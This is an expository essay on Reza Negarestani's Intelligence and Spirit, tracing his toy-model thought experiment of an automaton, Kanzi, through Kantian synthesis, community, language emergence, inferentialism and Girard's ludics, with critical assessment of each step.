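# Reza Negarestani's toy model of an automaton growing into general intelligence

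## What the thought experiment asks and how a toy model works

Reza Negarestani is an Iranian philosopher who trained as a systems engineer. He grew up in Shiraz, partly during the Iran–Iraq war. He told Fabio Gironi in *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind* that he went into systems engineering because it looked closer to philosophy. His first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), mixed horror fiction with theory. His second, *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), is a nearly 600-page work of systematic philosophy about what a mind is and what it would take to make one artificially.

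The book centres on a thought experiment in which Negarestani imagines a simple automaton with sensors and asks what one would have to add to it before it counted as a general intelligence. He calls the automaton Kanzi, often shortened to K, and a review in Triple Ampersand (2019) describes its development as a thread running through the text.

In a lecture manuscript that covers the same ground as the book's second chapter, *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, Negarestani defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an artificial agent, or a system of several agents, with at least all the theoretical capacities of a human being, for knowing things, and all the practical ones, for deciding and acting. His earlier essay in the journal e-flux lists some of these capacities: reasoning, deliberation, many kinds of learning, and forming beliefs that do not depend on what one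 perceives at the moment.

### A question in Kant's form

At the book's New York launch, its editor, Robin Mackay, called the exercise a Kantian thought experiment, in a conversation published as Negarestani and Mackay's *Reengineering Philosophy*. Immanuel Kant took it as given that people have coherent experience and objective knowledge, and asked what must be in place for that to be possible. The answers to such a question are conditions of possibility, which differ from causes. For example, chess cannot exist without rules that settle which moves are legal, whatever the pieces are made of and however the game came about.

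Kant set out to explain knowledge, and Negarestani reads his account of the mind as a fortunate by-product. The method starts from what a mind can do and works back to the capacities it needs to do it. For Kant, sensibility (the capacity to receive impressions) is nested inside imagination, imagination inside understanding (the use of concepts), and understanding inside reason. Each level has its own rules and needs its own description. Negarestani takes this as a reason to distrust any search for one master algorithm of the mind.

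The thought experiment reverses Kant's analysis, which started from a complete human mind and broke it into parts. Negarestani starts with a machine that has very few abilities and builds it up. Wherever the machine can't do something a mind can, he asks what kind of thing it would need in order to do it, and adds that to the list of requirements.

### What Hegel adds

Mackay picks out two ideas from G. W. F. Hegel that change the Kantian picture. The first is that a mind is what it does, so no special substance, biological or otherwise, makes something a mind. The second is that minds belong to communities. Hegel's word *Geist*, translated as "spirit" or "mind", refers to mind as the shared, historical achievement of people with a common language.

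Negarestani has another reason for bringing in Hegel. Kant treated the basic forms of human experience, especially space and time, as fixed. Hegel asked where such forms come from and whether they could be different. On this view, an agent has a history in which its conception of itself guides how it changes, and each change gives it a new conception of itself.

The theory of language comes from two American philosophers. Wilfrid Sellars held that inner thought takes its structure from public speech, and that sensation without concepts does not count as knowledge. Robert Brandom built on Sellars to develop an inferentialist account of meaning, in which the content of a concept consists of what follows from applying it and what would justify applying it. In Negarestani's example, someone who judges that a thing is blue is also committed to its being coloured and not red. Someone who grasped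 none of these connections would not have the concept of blue.

These commitments are substantial, and a reader who thinks that a mind could exist alone, or think without language, will not accept them at the outset. Negarestani uses the toy model to keep such commitments in view.

### Toy models, small and big

Negarestani thinks that all theories rest on a metatheory, a layer of assumptions that governs how to interpret their parts, and that this layer stays hidden in ordinary scientific work. For example, an astronomer who treats planets as points assumes that their size does not matter for the purpose, and may stop noticing the assumption after enough successful predictions. A toy model is simple enough to make these assumptions visible. Because it has only a few parts, one can change an assumption and see how that affects the rest.

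A small toy model is a stripped-down version of one theory. A big toy model combines several theories, including some that seem incompatible, such as general relativity and quantum mechanics, and must preserve what is distinctive in each. Negarestani formalizes this with Chu spaces, a construction from category theory. A Chu space consists of two sets and a function that assigns a value to every pair with one member from each set. For example, one set might contain the possible states of a physical system and the other the questions a measurement could settle about it, with the answers as values. This format is general enough to represent theories with very different contents together, and mappings between Chu spaces show where the structure of one carries over to another.

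Negarestani argues that a model of AGI has to be big because no single science covers the whole of mind. He would draw on physics, evolutionary biology, neuroscience, developmental psychology, the design of multi-agent systems, linguistics and computer science. He blames earlier setbacks in AI on researchers who relied on one of these sources and mistook it for the whole. Symbolic AI did well with rule-governed manipulation of symbols, and its proponents concluded that thinking is symbol manipulation. He thinks people make the same mistake when they treat statistical learning as a general model of intelligence, and he expected development on that basis to stall. That prediction looks wrong so far, since statistical learning has kept advancing. His methodological point can still hold, because a method may succeed at many tasks even if the picture of the mind that its users attach to it is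 incomplete.

On 8 November 2018, the day after the launch, the publisher Urbanomic also released a physical toy, the Toy Model AGI Playset, in an edition of 50. *Unboxing the Machines* (Urbanomic, 2018) describes the set. The box held vintage Lego parts, assembly instructions, a map of the book's argument and stickers, including one of a "Psychedelic Sellars". The bricks stand for the conditions of being a minded subject. Buyers could rebuild the figure of the human from different pieces, and were on the right track as long as the pieces fitted together.

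Fit is a weak test because it shows only that one set of conditions is consistent, and other sets may be consistent too. In the manuscript, Negarestani also wants the model to draw on falsifiable concepts, and he writes that, after a good deal of play, "one learns from it by breaking it in the real universe".

### Should AGI resemble humans?

For Negarestani, whether AGI should mirror or diverge from the human depends on what "human" refers to. AGI should diverge if the word refers to a particular body, a biological substrate or one local way of experiencing the world, but should mirror the human, whatever it runs on, if the word refers to a set of abilities. These are the abilities to revise oneself, weigh values, act for a purpose on the basis of objective knowledge, and deal deliberately with others, including through negotiation, persuasion, threats and plotting.

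He calls the approach that skips this question hard parochialism. A hard parochialist expects general intelligence to result from combining enough of the intelligent behaviour found throughout nature, such as solving problems or learning from regularities. On this view, the difference between a clever animal and a scientist is one of quantity. Negarestani objects that this leaves the concept of general intelligence with too little content to pick anything out. He thinks the hard parochialist and the sceptic who believes that only biology can produce a mind both start from a picture of the human as a certain kind of organism with a certain kind of experience. The hard parochialist reduces that picture so far that almost any machine could match it, while the sceptic makes it too demanding for any machine.

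Soft parochialism means copying human functions without copying the human body. Negarestani thinks this is necessary but insufficient, because a list of the human mind's functions is likely to mix what any mind needs with things that merely happen to be true of humans. He attributes the problem to what he calls transcendental structures, the features of an agent's make-up that shape how it can experience anything. Some are bodily, such as the nervous system and the way an animal moves. Others are linguistic, like the grammar of natural languages, or belong to a scientific tradition, an economy or a culture. People describe intelligence from inside these structures, so they can build them into the description without noticing. At the launch, he gave the example of an AI that makes coffee taste good to humans. It meets a standard based on human taste buds, which a general intelligence has no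 reason to care about.

Negarestani therefore wants to combine functional mirroring with a critique of transcendental structure. The work involves first separating what is necessary for agency from what is peculiar to humans, then exploring how the peculiar features might vary, and finally building systems in which they do vary. He pictures this work running in parallel with AGI research, which need not wait for its results. He also warns that people who reject the human model altogether are the most likely to reproduce human quirks, because they have given up the conceptual tools for noticing them.

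### Boltzmann and the direction of time

The manuscript's worked example of such a critique comes from physics. People experience time as running one way, and the second law of thermodynamics seems to support this, since entropy, which is higher for the more probable overall states of a system, tends to increase. Yet the mechanical laws that govern the particles work equally well in both directions of time. In the late nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann tried to derive the second law from these mechanical laws. He divided the possible positions and momenta of a gas's molecules into small cells of equal size and worked out how collisions redistribute the molecules among them. Whatever distribution he began with, the gas approached the same final one, while a quantity H, equivalent to minus the entropy, decreased.

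But this counting argument has no direction in time, so it gives equal grounds for expecting higher entropy in the past, and the puzzle becomes why entropy was ever low. Boltzmann's result got its direction from an assumption about collisions, the *Stosszahlansatz*, that molecules' velocities are uncorrelated before they collide but may be correlated afterwards. This sounds like common sense to a human observer, but nothing in the time-symmetric mechanics supports it. Boltzmann later regarded the single direction of time as an illusion of a restricted viewpoint. He compared it to "down", which has a meaning at a given place on the Earth's surface but not for the universe as a whole. Negarestani objects that even then Boltzmann did not see how far the human sense of time had shaped his description of the molecules.

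The lesson for AGI is that an agent needs some way to order its impressions and some awareness of that order. Its method of ordering, its type of memory and whether its language has tenses like ours can all vary. To support this, Negarestani needs only his modest conclusion that nobody can validly infer the nature of time from how time feels. He also considers a drastic conclusion, that the notions of cause, state and initial condition across much of science share the bias and may have to be abandoned, but the thought experiment doesn't depend on it.

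Boltzmann's case partly answers an obvious worry about the project, that people cannot inspect their own perspective from outside. He had an ordinary human sense of time, yet he could use mathematics to question it. But one success in physics does not provide a method for other fields. It is much less clear how to separate what is necessary from what is merely human in language, on which most of Kanzi's development depends.

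### What kind of claim the model makes

When Mackay asked whether a real intelligence would need sexuality or dreams, Negarestani called this a pseudo-problem and said that AI's first task is to draw up a critical, non-arbitrary list of conditions of possibility. The toy model is an attempt at such a list. It does not predict when AGI will arrive, and the order of its stages is not a history of how minds evolved.

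The toy model can show an engineer what a design may not omit, but very little about how to supply it, so it isn't a blueprint either. In Urbanomic's *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, an extract from chapter 5, Negarestani gives the automaton a community of other automata and devices for making sounds. He calls the community simply necessary. The automata also need some way to communicate, but he grants that another toy universe could meet this need without the sound devices. Negarestani wrote in e-flux that knowing the necessary conditions of thinking is "already a basic roadmap" for realizing it artificially. This is true only in a limited sense, because meeting every necessary condition on a list does not guarantee the result.

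Claims of necessity can at least be refuted. A single agent with the full range of human abilities and no community behind it, past or present, would refute the claim that a community is necessary. An argument that Negarestani had mistaken a peculiarity of humans for a requirement of mind would also refute it, and his own critique is meant to catch that error.

Kanzi's development takes up most of the book from chapter 3 onwards. In Urbanomic's extract from that chapter, Kanzi starts with wired-in goals, enough wiring to connect inputs to behaviour, several kinds of sensor and a flexible memory, and acquires a perspective in space and time. Chapter 4 leaves the automaton aside to discuss Boltzmann. In chapter 5 Kanzi joins the community and becomes what the philosopher Jay Rosenberg called a CHILD, a "Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree", in the care of two language-using automata,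 S and M. In chapter 6 Negarestani goes back to ask how there could be language at all, because, as he admits in Urbanomic's extract from the chapter, S and M already had what the experiment was supposed to explain. In chapter 7 he looks for the passage from syntax to meaning in the interaction between speakers. Chapter 8 turns from the automaton to the philosophy of intelligence in general.

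## From sensors to self-consciousness

The thought experiment begins with a machine that has a body but is alone. Its goals centre on keeping itself in working order. In Urbanomic's extract from chapter 3, these goals recur, vary in complexity and put more or less pressure on the machine, much as hunger and thirst do on an animal. The machine also has limited time and resources for processing information. Negarestani treats such limits as part of being an agent, because every computation takes time and resources. He compares an agent without them to a supernatural being.

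The wiring connects what the automaton senses to what it does. Low-level modules process the input, higher-level modules mediate between them, and selected results go to a global workspace that the parts controlling behaviour can use. This lets the automaton respond reliably to differences in its surroundings. A thermostat does that too, but it responds in one way to one kind of difference, whereas the automaton adapts its behaviour to many kinds.

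The automaton has several kinds of sensor and combines their data. For example, a rustle and a moving shape from the same place are less ambiguous together than either is alone. Its memory stores, retrieves and discards impressions, and helps it simulate what may come next. A diagram in Negarestani's lecture manuscript adds effectors, the parts that act on the world, and an internal model that compresses the incoming data. As the automaton develops, this model becomes more complex but smaller, and the automaton's behaviour becomes more varied.

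### What the automaton registers

In *Spirit in the Crypt*, Le (2019) retells a scene that Negarestani adapts from the opening of Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. To the automaton, a fuzzy grey item emerges from behind another fuzzy item, approaches a black pattern and makes a noise. A person would see a monkey come out from behind a bush and walk up to a monolith, but the automaton has no concept of any of these things.

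The automaton registers movement and where items are in relation to one another and to itself. According to Le, it is also aware that impressions come one after another, remembers them, and can anticipate and respond to them in line with its preferences. For example, if trouble has followed a noise before, the automaton can back away when it hears that noise again.

The automaton can't think that the grey item caused the noise, or that the item would still have been there if the automaton had looked away. It also can't think that its impressions are its own, or that they might mislead it. Negarestani's manuscript distinguishes what one sees of a thing from what one sees it as. The automaton sees something of the monkey, a grey patch, but does not see the patch as a monkey.

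Negarestani explains the difference with Kant's account of synthesis, the combining of impressions into an experience of objects. Kant distinguished three syntheses. The first, apprehension, deals with impressions that arrive together. For example, the sensors may deliver grey, brown, black and a rustle all at once. Apprehension makes these impressions distinct by giving them different locations in space and time.

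By the time the grey item reaches the black pattern, the impression of it beside the bush is over. The synthesis of reproduction uses memory to combine earlier impressions with the current one. The machine then has a stable image of one moving item instead of a series of unrelated snapshots. Kant assigned both syntheses to imagination, by which he meant the capacity to represent an object even when it is not present to the senses.

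Apprehension and reproduction are enough to give the machine a perspective in space and time. They locate items relative to the machine and preserve the order in which the items affected it. Neither requires a concept, because the machine's behaviour can reflect this order even if the machine can't state it. A cat that sees a mouse run under one end of a sofa may wait at the other end, and we can explain this without supposing that the cat has made a judgement about mice or sofas.

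The synthesis of recognition also requires treating past and present representations as belonging to one object, and a concept supplies the rule for doing so. The concept of a monkey, for example, determines which shapes, movements and noises count as aspects of the same animal. Negarestani compares this to building a Lego robot. The bricks correspond to the images, and the design of the finished robot determines which bricks belong in it and how they fit together. Someone without the design could stack the bricks, but no arrangement would be right or wrong.

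The first two syntheses resemble predictive processing, the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory input and adjusts when a prediction fails. Moynihan (2019), in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, treats that theory as a successor to the view that the mind actively constructs its experience. Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019) describes predictive processing's account of perception as convincing and backed by experimental data. So this part of the thought experiment is fairly well supported.

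When a prediction fails, the automaton only predicts differently next time. It can't yet make a claim that could be false, as a person does in saying "that was a bear". In the chapter 5 extract, Negarestani calls it a subject only in a thin sense. It picks out associations in what appears to it but can't criticise them.

### Is the description circular?

The description of the scene depends on concepts such as "item", "behind" and "before". A critic could therefore object that Negarestani has credited the machine with the structure whose origin he wants to explain. He takes a broader form of this worry seriously. In his conversation with Mackay, he asked whether people who recognize behaviour only by analogy with their own reasoning are endlessly projecting their own image into the universe.

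Negarestani replies in the manuscript that the circle is virtuous, for two reasons. First, people can describe any kind of order only through language, so they have to describe the machine by analogy with themselves. Second, the machine's causal interactions with its surroundings have an order of their own, which concepts reflect and make explicit. He adds that the structures of human language evolved in part from structures of this kind.

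Negarestani also intends the analogy to be temporary. At each step he adds an ability to the machine, and another part of the description becomes literally true. He claims that whatever turns the machine's as-if awareness into conceptual awareness is the same thing that makes it a self-conscious intelligence. By the end, the machine would itself have the concepts that people used to describe it at the start.

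The first reason shows that people can't avoid the analogy, but not that it is accurate. The second is stronger because one can check it case by case. For example, an engineer could replace "behind" with a description of how the grey patch shrinks along one edge of the black one, and how the machine then turns its camera towards the opposite edge. If that description explains what the machine does, "behind" was harmless shorthand.

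The word "awareness" is harder to replace. A description of the machine's inputs and outputs leaves open whether it is aware of anything or merely responds. Negarestani needs awareness at this stage because he later builds an awareness of awareness on it. He could answer that awareness is just the right kind of responding, since he holds that a mind is what it does, but the critic would want an argument for that.

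The analogy disappears by the end only if the later steps succeed. Even then, the finished machine may have the human peculiarities that Negarestani wants to screen out.

### Whose sense of time?

Negarestani's main example of such a peculiarity is the human experience of time. *Some Unsettling Kantian News as Delivered by Boltzmann*, an extract from chapter 4 published by Urbanomic, describes the automaton's awareness of past, present and future as a contingent product of how it responds to things and how its memory works.

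Negarestani draws support from Boltzmann's later suggestion that living beings call one direction of time "the past" because entropy is lower in that direction. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whom Negarestani quotes, reasoned that if the universe entered a long period of falling entropy, long after our era, beings living then would count time in the opposite direction to ours. Neither they nor we would find out, because aeons without life would separate us.

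Such beings would order their impressions and be aware of the order, which is all that Negarestani requires. They are a reason not to treat the human direction of time as a feature of the whole universe. But they don't show that a mind could experience time differently, since they too would remember a lower-entropy past and expect a higher-entropy future. Time would presumably feel the same to them as it does to us. The manuscript presents agents with a really different experience of time as a subject for research and doesn't work out an example.

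### Kanzi joins a community

So far the automaton has only its own impressions to go on. In chapter 5 Negarestani adds a structure outside the machine, namely a community. In Urbanomic's extract from that chapter, the community is a multi-agent system in which each member is part of every other member's environment. Interaction makes the members more likely to attain their goals, while they also have to deal with their physical surroundings. They communicate through devices that produce more or less continuous sounds.

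This chapter also names the automaton Kanzi, which Moynihan traces to a bonobo with an aptitude for learning artificial languages. The bonobo signed for "stick" and "marshmallow" near a fire, then made himself a dessert. When the automaton finally has an objective world in view, Negarestani imagines it toasting a marshmallow under the stars. The names of its two guardians, S and M, are short for Sue and Matata, which are also the names of Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, the primatologist who worked with the bonobo, and the bonobo who raised him.

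The guardians already have language, which Negarestani accounts for only later. Le sets out the steps by which Kanzi learns from them. Negarestani bases these steps on Rosenberg's account of how inner sense, the mind's registering of its own states, develops into thought. At first the guardians' sounds are only noises to Kanzi. To understand them, it has to grasp how the guardians use them to present the world. For example, S and M make a certain sound when the grey item has moved behind the black pattern, and Kanzi learns to assign the sound to that state of affairs.

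Kanzi can then connect the sound to the record it already keeps of its own impressions and their order. Negarestani calls this record-keeping a meta-awareness, meaning an awareness of an awareness. When Kanzi maps the guardians' report onto its own record of the same event, it acquires a labelled meta-awareness. The record alone can affect only Kanzi's own behaviour, but the label lets Kanzi make a report that others can recognize, compare with their own and dispute. This is how Negarestani applies Sellars's view that inner thought takes its structure from public speech.

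The guardians also draw Kanzi's attention to things outside its own interests, and some of their reports contradict its impressions. They supply counterfactuals, such as what Kanzi would register if it stood somewhere else. Kanzi now has to fit reports from several viewpoints into a picture of one world. In doing so, it comes to distinguish how things seem from how they are, a distinction Le considers necessary for judging objectively what is true or false.

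### Two reports of one event

In an invented example, Kanzi stands south of the black pattern and S stands east of it, both facing it. The grey item stops on the north side, with one edge still visible to Kanzi. Kanzi makes the sound for "grey behind black", while S makes the sound for "grey to the right of black". Both reports are correct, and each depends on where the speaker stands. If Kanzi treated each sound as the label of a different arrangement, it would have to conclude that one of the reports was false.

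Then the grey item moves completely out of Kanzi's view. Kanzi makes the sound for "grey gone", and S repeats its earlier report. This time the reports can't both be true. Kanzi walks round to where S is standing and registers the grey item again. It can now revise its own report to say that the grey item seemed to be gone but was behind the black pattern all along. Kanzi's sensors worked properly throughout, and the mistake was in its claim.

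Counting reports would not have settled whether the grey item was gone. If M had been standing next to Kanzi, it might have agreed that the item was gone, and the two would have outvoted S and been wrong. So "is" can't simply mean "seems so to most of us", and Kanzi needs reasons for preferring one report to another.

Negarestani's case that Kanzi needed S has to rest on the difference between adjusting and being mistaken. A sceptic may point out that Kanzi could have walked round the black pattern alone, and that it could already use one sensor to correct another. A lone machine that finds the grey item again can update its model, but it has made no public claim that it would have to withdraw.

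That distinction is reasonable, but disagreement alone may not be enough to move Kanzi across it. Kanzi could treat S as one more sensor at some distance from its body, and give its signals whatever weight had worked best in the past. Something has to lead Kanzi to treat a false report as one it ought to correct. Triple Ampersand lists how such normative judgements emerge among the questions the book leaves open.

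### From "it" to "I, or we"

Kanzi's sense of itself develops along with its picture of the world. To judge that the grey item had only seemed to be gone, it has to attribute the earlier report to itself and not to S, and recognize itself as the one who now knows better. This is apperception, Kant's term for awareness of one's experiences as one's own. Negarestani's manuscript quotes Rosenberg's formulation that the same activities unify both the world one represents and the self that represents it.

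Kant wrote of "this I or he or it, the thing which thinks", and Moynihan points out that Negarestani changes the phrase to "this I, or we or it". Kanzi starts as an "it", a machine in which processes take place. It becomes an "I" when it can take responsibility for a report. On Negarestani's account, it can do this only as part of a "we", whose members share a language and can challenge one another's claims. As Kanzi adds the others' partial pictures to its own, its view of the world depends less on its own position.

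Kanzi is now what Rosenberg, in *The Thinking Self* (1986), called a CHILD. According to Moynihan, the term covers any human infant or artificial agent that is just beginning to be accountable for what it thinks and claims. In Urbanomic's extract from chapter 6, Kanzi's interactions with its surroundings at this stage depend on its interactions with its guardians.

On the inferentialist account of concepts, nobody can have one concept without having many others, so it is hard to see how anyone could acquire a first one. The "low degree" in Rosenberg's acronym helps with this difficulty, because a CHILD can have a few of the connections between concepts while lacking most of them. For example, Kanzi might withdraw "grey gone" when it finds the grey item, without yet knowing that whatever is grey has a surface.

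Moynihan quotes a remark of Wittgenstein's that Brandom often repeats, "Light dawns gradually over the whole." On this picture, Kanzi need not acquire its first concept at a single moment. Still, it must have some of the connections, which a machine that had only matched sounds to situations one by one would lack entirely.

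## From child to adult speaker, and where language comes from

A CHILD can make a few claims and take some of them back. To become a full general intelligence, it must get better at finding structure in the world and in its own thoughts and actions. Negarestani attributes this progress to education in Urbanomic's extract from chapter 6, and he devotes about sixteen pages of the book to a curriculum for a child AGI.

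The curriculum trains abilities more than it supplies facts. A blog essay, *Education after Deconstruction (Or, A Critique of Negarestani)* (2024), quotes a passage in which Negarestani compares it to primary education. The child comes to recognize how mind and world depend on each other, and how theory and object do too. Suppose Kanzi expects the grey item to come out from behind the black pattern, but it doesn't. Kanzi may have missed a fact, such as a hole in the ground, or it may have a wrong idea of how grey items move. An educated Kanzi would know that its own theory could be at fault and would look for a way to check.

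In his conversation with Mackay, Negarestani says the agent eventually goes from navigating its surroundings to postulating a far larger world, and arrives at what Boltzmann called new facts of experience. Human beings did something similar when they concluded that the Earth moves. This goal is clear enough, but an engineer would also need exercises for the agent and a test of whether it can revise its theories or has only memorized the answers.

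### Turing's child machine

Moynihan traces the idea of a curriculum to Alan Turing, who proposed educating a machine instead of programming an adult mind directly. In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing compared the cortex of a human infant to an unorganized machine that suitable training could organize. One of his designs had a "pleasure" input that made the machine's tentative responses permanent and a "pain" input that cancelled them. Working on paper, Turing trained a modified version into a universal computer, but the method disappointed him because it was too unlike the way people teach children.

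In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism and a lot of blank space, which would make it easy to program. He also saw that rewards and punishments carry too little information for the machine to learn everything from them. The machine would therefore take orders in a symbolic language, and he considered building in a system of logical inference.

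Negarestani admires Turing for thinking about minds in general and not only about particular tasks. He differs from Turing most clearly on language. Turing gave his machine a ready-made symbolic language, while Negarestani wants to know how such a language is possible. They also differ on what counts as success. In Turing's 1950 test, a machine succeeds if it can pass for a human in conversation. Negarestani told Mackay that conservative tests like this correspond to a narrow idea of the human, and he expects a properly educated machine to change what people mean by a mind.

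Turing and Negarestani agree more about the role of other people than one might expect. Turing wrote in 1948 that an isolated person develops no intellectual power. He thought people have to absorb the techniques of others for their first twenty years or so, and that the human community as a whole carries out the search for new ones. In his account, the community supplies a mind with methods. Negarestani's claim is much stronger, because he thinks the community makes it possible for a mind to have thoughts that are true or false at all. Turing's remarks don't establish that.

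### The guardians already had language

At the start of chapter 6, Negarestani admits that Kanzi's progress looked "suspiciously straightforward". He says that bringing in S and M as finished general intelligences was a sleight of hand.

Negarestani's first repair is to replace S and M with two human beings. He considers this easy and sound, since human speakers exist and nobody has to explain how to construct them. This may be enough for an engineer who wants to raise one artificial intelligence, but Negarestani finds it insufficient because he is looking for the conditions that make general intelligence possible, and he thinks language is one of them. The existence of human guardians shows that these conditions have been met somewhere, but it doesn't explain what the conditions are.

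Sellars's account of how children learn to speak makes the difficulty sharper. Adults know how a child ought to respond, for example by saying "red" when it sees red things in good light. They correct the child until it does, and the child learns to understand the rule and apply it to itself only later. This explains how children learn from parents who can already speak, but not how the first speakers learned without such parents.

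Human guardians would also teach Kanzi a human language, with the tenses and categories that Negarestani wants to be able to vary.

According to *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, Negarestani gives language so much weight because he sees it as a medium in which a community thinks and stores its thoughts, as well as a means of communication. He must therefore explain how language could arise among automata that have none.

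### From calls to symbols

The account begins with what Sellars called picturing, a one-to-one match between patterns in the world and patterns in a system. If a grey patch appears and a noise follows, Kanzi enters one internal state and then another. The two states picture the two events, and neither state requires a concept.

Le gives Negarestani's example of an animal that makes an alarm call when it sees a predator. Other animals come to associate the call with predators, but the call doesn't indicate which predator is near or exactly where it is. Vervet monkeys have different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, but a system that gives every situation its own call needs a new call for every new situation. With ten kinds of item and ten places, Kanzi would need a hundred calls to report where an item was. Given a rule for combining sounds, Kanzi could make the same reports with ten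 sounds for items and ten for places.

Initially, the automata have no separate sounds to combine because their devices produce a more or less continuous stream. Negarestani proposes that their vocalizations settle, through repeated use, into a small stock of roughly distinct sounds. At first these sounds represent nothing, just as the consonant "b" has no meaning of its own but helps make up many words.

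This step is specific enough to build, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer described a similar simulation in *The Self-Organization of Speech Sounds* (2005). His agents had a model vocal tract, a model ear and neural maps linking the two. They babbled at random, and hearing a sound made an agent slightly more likely to produce similar ones. Small accidental clusters of similar sounds grew until each population shared a few distinct sounds, although nothing rewarded the agents for communicating or imitating one another.

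Next, the sounds have to acquire uses. In Le's retelling, Kanzi learns from S and M that one sound stands for the type of predator and another for its location. If S and M already speak, the account again assumes guardians who have language, so S and M have to start without it too. Simple signals can develop without prior language. In the games that the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969), one player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a second player acts on it. Both benefit if the act suits the state. In the simplest versions, players who merely repeat what has worked can settle on a shared code that nobody taught them.

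For Negarestani, a shared code becomes a language only when its symbols stand in relations to one another. These relations let speakers connect one picture with another, so Kanzi can say that the grey item "was there" and "is now next to the monolith". The word "was" doesn't correspond to anything in the present scene, and "not" doesn't correspond to anything in any scene. Such words function by changing what can be inferred from the rest of the sentence.

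Symbols can also go inside larger symbols, as in "the item behind the item that moved". Triple Ampersand describes this recursive embedding as central to Negarestani's treatment of syntax, and as one of his departures from Sellars. Embedding lets a finite stock of sounds yield an unlimited number of expressions. But a rule that permits embedding only describes the result, and the convergence of sounds doesn't explain how automata would come to follow that rule.

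### What "red" commits a speaker to

A machine could produce well-formed strings of symbols without meaning anything by them. In chapter 7, Negarestani uses Brandom's inferentialism to explain how this differs from making a claim. On this view, noises count as claims only if the speakers can draw inferences from them under shared rules.

Le uses the word "red" as an example. Kanzi's claim that a block is red implies that the block is coloured and rules out its being green. If asked for a reason, Kanzi could answer, "I saw it in daylight." A parrot that said "red" at red things might be just as reliable as Kanzi, but it could not draw these conclusions or give a reason.

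Now S objects that the block is red mixed with blue. Kanzi looks again and accepts the objection, so it withdraws "red" and says "purple". Some consequences of calling the block red still hold, since it is coloured and not green. But if Kanzi had concluded that the block belonged in the box for red things, it now has to take the block out.

Le describes the outcome as a new rule, but this exchange changes only which word Kanzi applies to the block. The rules for "red" and "purple" stay the same. Kanzi could instead have replied that a slightly bluish red is still red. If S had accepted that, the two of them would have changed what "red" excludes, and so changed the concept. Negarestani needs this deeper kind of revision because he wants an intelligence that can rework its concepts as well as correct its reports.

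It is easy to program a computer with a short list of rules so that it infers "coloured" from "red" and rejects "red and green all over". It is much harder to say what would make the computer answerable to those rules, a difficulty that Kanzi's false report about the grey item already raised. Negarestani thinks interaction between speakers makes them answerable to the rules, which is why he also wants a different picture of computation.

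### Computation as interaction

In "Revolution Backwards", published in the collection *Alleys of Your Mind* (2015), Negarestani criticizes the usual picture of a computer as something that receives an input, follows a fixed procedure and delivers an output. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, shuts out its environment while it works. Any unpredictable outside event during that time counts only as a disturbance.

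He prefers an approach he associates with the computer scientists Samson Abramsky and Peter Wegner, who treat interaction as part of computation itself. Each system's behaviour develops in response to the others, as in a game where every move depends on the moves before it. In the same essay, Negarestani distinguishes a monological view of inference, which considers only how a conclusion follows from its premises, from a dialogical view, which also considers the people who make claims and contest them. He thinks the richer layers of meaning come from this contest.

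The interactive approach suits conversation. Kanzi can't take a whole discussion about the block as input and then compute its part, because what S says at the third step depends on what Kanzi said at the second. This doesn't show that conversation is beyond a Turing machine, which can carry out each step of a program that takes one remark at a time, updates its memory and replies. Turing's 1936 paper introducing his model also describes machines that pause for an outside operator's choice, and his child machine learns by interacting with a teacher. Negarestani's argument requires only that we describe conversation as an exchange rather than a single calculation, as the interactive approach does.

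He claims only that interactive computation could generate the meaning relations of language "in principle". To find the right models and algorithms, researchers would first have to determine which activities make a group of agents count as speakers.

### A dialogue in ludics

Negarestani uses ludics, a theory by the French logician Jean-Yves Girard, to give a precise account of interaction. Logicians usually begin with formulas and rules, then ask which proofs are correct. In *Locus Solum* (2001), Girard instead began with strategies for a dialogue and recovered the formulas from how the strategies interact.

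Girard called a strategy a design. A design contains addresses instead of propositions. An address is a place in the dialogue where a player can move. A player moves by choosing an available address and opening new ones below it, where the other player can respond. A player can also end the dialogue by giving up, a move Girard called the daimon.

The dispute about the block gives a small example:

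1. Kanzi claims that the block is red. This is a move at address 0, and it opens 0.1, where S can ask for evidence, and 0.2, where S can dispute a consequence.
2. S moves at 0.2 and says that the block has blue in it. This opens 0.2.1, where Kanzi can reply.
3. Kanzi has no reply and plays the daimon. It has conceded, and the dialogue is over.

With a different design, Kanzi could have answered at 0.2.1 that the blue was a reflection of the sky. That would have opened 0.2.1.1, and S would have had to respond or give up. In either case the two designs are compatible, or what Girard calls orthogonal, because their interaction ends with a daimon.

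Designs can also fail to fit together. If S's move at 0.2 had opened two addresses, and Kanzi's design provided only for a move that opens one, the interaction would break down without anyone conceding. An interaction could also go on forever. The players don't need a referee to decide whether a challenge is legitimate, because they find out by trying to continue.

According to *Education after Deconstruction*, Negarestani treats sociality as a formal condition, an interaction that can be worked out logically and computationally, and objects that Brandom ties it too closely to actual social life. The blog essay's author criticizes Negarestani's view, drawing on the philosopher Kojin Karatani to argue that a real teacher has to reach a pupil who does not yet share the teacher's rules, and that the attempt can fail. Negarestani, by contrast, writes of a philosophical dialogue in which "the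 solution naturally assembles itself from the exchanges".

This criticism applies less to ludics itself than to Negarestani's remark, because ludics allows for two players who can't engage with each other at all. But it still partly applies, because a design is a complete strategy, fixed before the dialogue begins. If Kanzi's design has no place for a certain challenge, it will fail in the same way each time. Ludics describes the failure exactly, but Kanzi would also need a way to learn from it and come back with a better design.

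A programmer could implement the dialogue about the block in an afternoon, but the program would track addresses, and only the programmer would understand the labels "red" and "blue". The addresses don't determine that blue is a relevant objection to red. Kanzi would have to learn that by dealing with coloured things and with other speakers.

### From untyped to typed processes

In programming, a type determines what a program can do with a piece of data. For example, it can multiply two numbers but not two names. Programmers usually define types in advance. Ludics starts with untyped designs, which can be set against one another, and derives the types from how they interact.

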